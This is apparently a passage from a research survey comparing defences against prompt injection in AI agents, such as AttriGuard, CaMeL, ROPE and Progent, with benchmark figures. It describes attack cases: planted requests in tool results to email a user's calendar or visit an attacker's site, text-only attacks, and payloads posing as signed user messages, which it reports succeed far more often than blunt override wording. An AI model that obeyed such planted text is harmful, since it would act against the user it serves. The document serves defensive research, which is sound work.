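$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c)=\log p_t(c)-\log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the actual results, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability if the results still supplied facts but could no longer steer the agent. If the probability of proposing to send an email is 90% in the first case and 1% in the second, the control effect is $\log 90$, or about 4.5, so the outside text is probably responsible for the proposal. If both probabilities are 90%, the effect is zero.

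Providers usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard makes do with a single second run. Suppose a forecast contains a request to email the user's calendar to a stranger:

1. The agent reads the forecast and proposes to send the email. The software holds the call.
2. A second model rewrites the forecast. It turns structured data into plain sentences and turns requests into reports, so that the text merely states that someone should send the calendar. A stricter setting also weakens any claim that the action is necessary.
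3. The agent runs again with the same user request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten forecast.
4. If it proposes the same call, the software carries it out. If it calls the same tool with different details, another model decides whether the original call still fits the user's request.
5. If it no longer proposes the call, the software blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

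He et al. tested a GPT-4.1-mini agent that always worked from the rewritten text. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6% under AttriGuard, because rewriting can lose details that a tool call needs.

Four fixed attacks never succeeded against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. With the defence, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama. Llama's completion rate fell most on travel tasks, which take up to 18 tool calls and so give the defence more chances to block a legitimate call. The average task took about three times as long, at 32 seconds on Gemini and 41 on Llama.

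In the same adaptive test that PromptArmor failed about a third of the time, AttriGuard failed in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 on Llama. With so few cases, the true rate on Gemini could be from about 2% to 16%. Raising the limit on Gemini from 200 tries to 500 did not change AttriGuard's failure rate, but it raised MELON's from 82% to 90%.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The payload only had to mention that more information was available there, and the agent visited it even after the rewriting. Visiting a page is often a sensible way to help a user, so the second run matched the first. AttriGuard is therefore weakest when the attacker's goal resembles something the user might have wanted. These are also the designers' own results, and unlike PIGuard or spotlighting, AttriGuard wasn't in either of the two broader retests.

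### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, prevents the model that plans the work from reading any outside text. Suppose a user asks an agent to get tomorrow's forecast for Leeds and email the chance of rain to Dana:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program. It fetches the forecast, extracts the chance of rain, looks up Dana in the user's contacts, and sends the email.
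2. The software runs the program. The forecast comes back, but the planning model never sees it.
3. A second model reads the forecast and extracts the chance of rain. It can't call any tools.
4. The software keeps track of where each value came from. The number came from the weather service and Dana's address from the user's contacts.
5. Before it sends the email, the software checks these origins against a security policy. The policy might allow a recipient from the user's contacts but not one from a weather report.

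If the forecast contains a request to send the calendar to a stranger, only the second model reads it. That model has no email tool, and the plan doesn't change. The policy covers cases where an attacker leaves the plan alone and tries to replace Dana's address.

The table gives Ma and colleagues' results on AgentDojo. The last column is the higher of the fixed and AutoDojo success rates.

| Model | User tasks, no defence | User tasks, CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL |
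|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.5% |

CaMeL has the best security record of the ten defences, and AutoDojo barely improved on the fixed attack against it. However, the agent loses much of its usefulness and runs slowly. On Gemini, He and colleagues measured an average of 165 seconds per task, compared with 11.5 without a defence. Someone also has to write policies for each set of tools, so Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on their second benchmark, AgentDyn, where an earlier study had found that it completed no tasks.

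Some of the loss follows from the design, because if a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planning model can't write the program without reading the list. Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests are also the most dangerous for agents with ordinary filters. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded 54% of the time when the outside text determined the action, 31% when it supplied only details such as an amount, and 17% when the user had specified everything. The 54% figure comes from only four user tasks, but the three kinds of request ranked in the same order without a defence.

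ROPE lets the agent read and plan as usual, but blocks a sensitive detail, such as a payment recipient, if it came from untrusted text and not from the user. With ROPE, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 59.6% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. ROPE and AutoDojo have the same lead author, so this result also needs an independent check.

Progent, which limits the agent to tools that fit the user's request, did about as well as ROPE on AgentDojo. But on AgentDyn, it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7% with the same model.

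### Attacks that change only what the agent says

Defences that check an agent's actions can't catch an attack that causes no action. AttriGuard, for example, returns any reply without a tool call straight to the user. The AttriGuard paper excludes attacks that need only text, such as one that makes an agent write a biased review of a paper. The marigold attack also needs only text.

CaMeL protects the plan, but the answer may still contain text that the second model took from the forecast. If the attacker's notes change what that model extracts, false or added words can reach the user even when the plan is legitimate. Tracking where text came from could help, for example if the software showed the user the source of each part of an answer, but a policy on tool calls doesn't do that.

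CaMeL's few failures in AutoDojo all occurred in the travel environment. This may be because an agent can meet some of AgentDojo's goals just by what it writes, but that is a guess.

A wrong answer can do as much damage as a wrong action. A user who reads a false account number may send the payment there themselves. A company also has to check what its software does with the answer, because in EchoLeak the data leaked when the app displayed the answer.

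Limits on tools leave the same gap for self-effacement jailbreaks. If planted text weakens a model's refusals and the user then asks a harmful question, the harm is in the reply. A limit on tools would stop the model from acting on a harmful request, but the model could still answer one.

### Which attacks the tests cover

All the tests of inbound and outbound defences above use prompt injection, and some also vary the register by wording attacks with the same goals in different voices. In He and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, payloads that bluntly told the agent to ignore its instructions succeeded 1.5% of the time, while payloads written as a signed message from the user succeeded 33.0% of the time. Spotlighting made no real difference to either rate (1.9% and 34.8%), PromptArmor kept both at about 1% or less, and AttriGuard and CaMeL stopped both kinds of payload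 completely.

This test does not isolate the effect of register, because the signed message also claims that the agent must do the attacker's task first, and developers have probably trained models against the blunt version for years.

The table's only entry for self-effacement is the limit on movement along the Assistant Axis, and the only defence aimed directly at style is the rewriting of user messages. Researchers tested both in chat, without tool results. "Fixed" means the payloads were written in advance, and "adaptive" means a search or people worked against the defence. An empty cell means no test described here covers that combination.

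| Defence | Prompt injection | Self-effacement | Register manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Fixed, adaptive | | Fixed, adaptive |
| Meta SecAlign | Fixed, adaptive | | Adaptive |
| PIGuard | Fixed, adaptive | | Fixed, adaptive |
| PromptArmor | Fixed, adaptive | | Fixed, adaptive |
| Tool result parsing | Fixed | | Fixed |
| Rai's detector for retrieved passages | Fixed | | |
| MELON | Fixed, adaptive | | Fixed, adaptive |
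| AttriGuard | Fixed, adaptive | | Fixed, adaptive |
| ROPE | Fixed, adaptive | | Adaptive |
| CaMeL | Fixed, adaptive | | Fixed, adaptive |
| Style rewriting | | | Fixed, chat only |
| Limit on movement along the Assistant Axis | | Fixed, chat only | |
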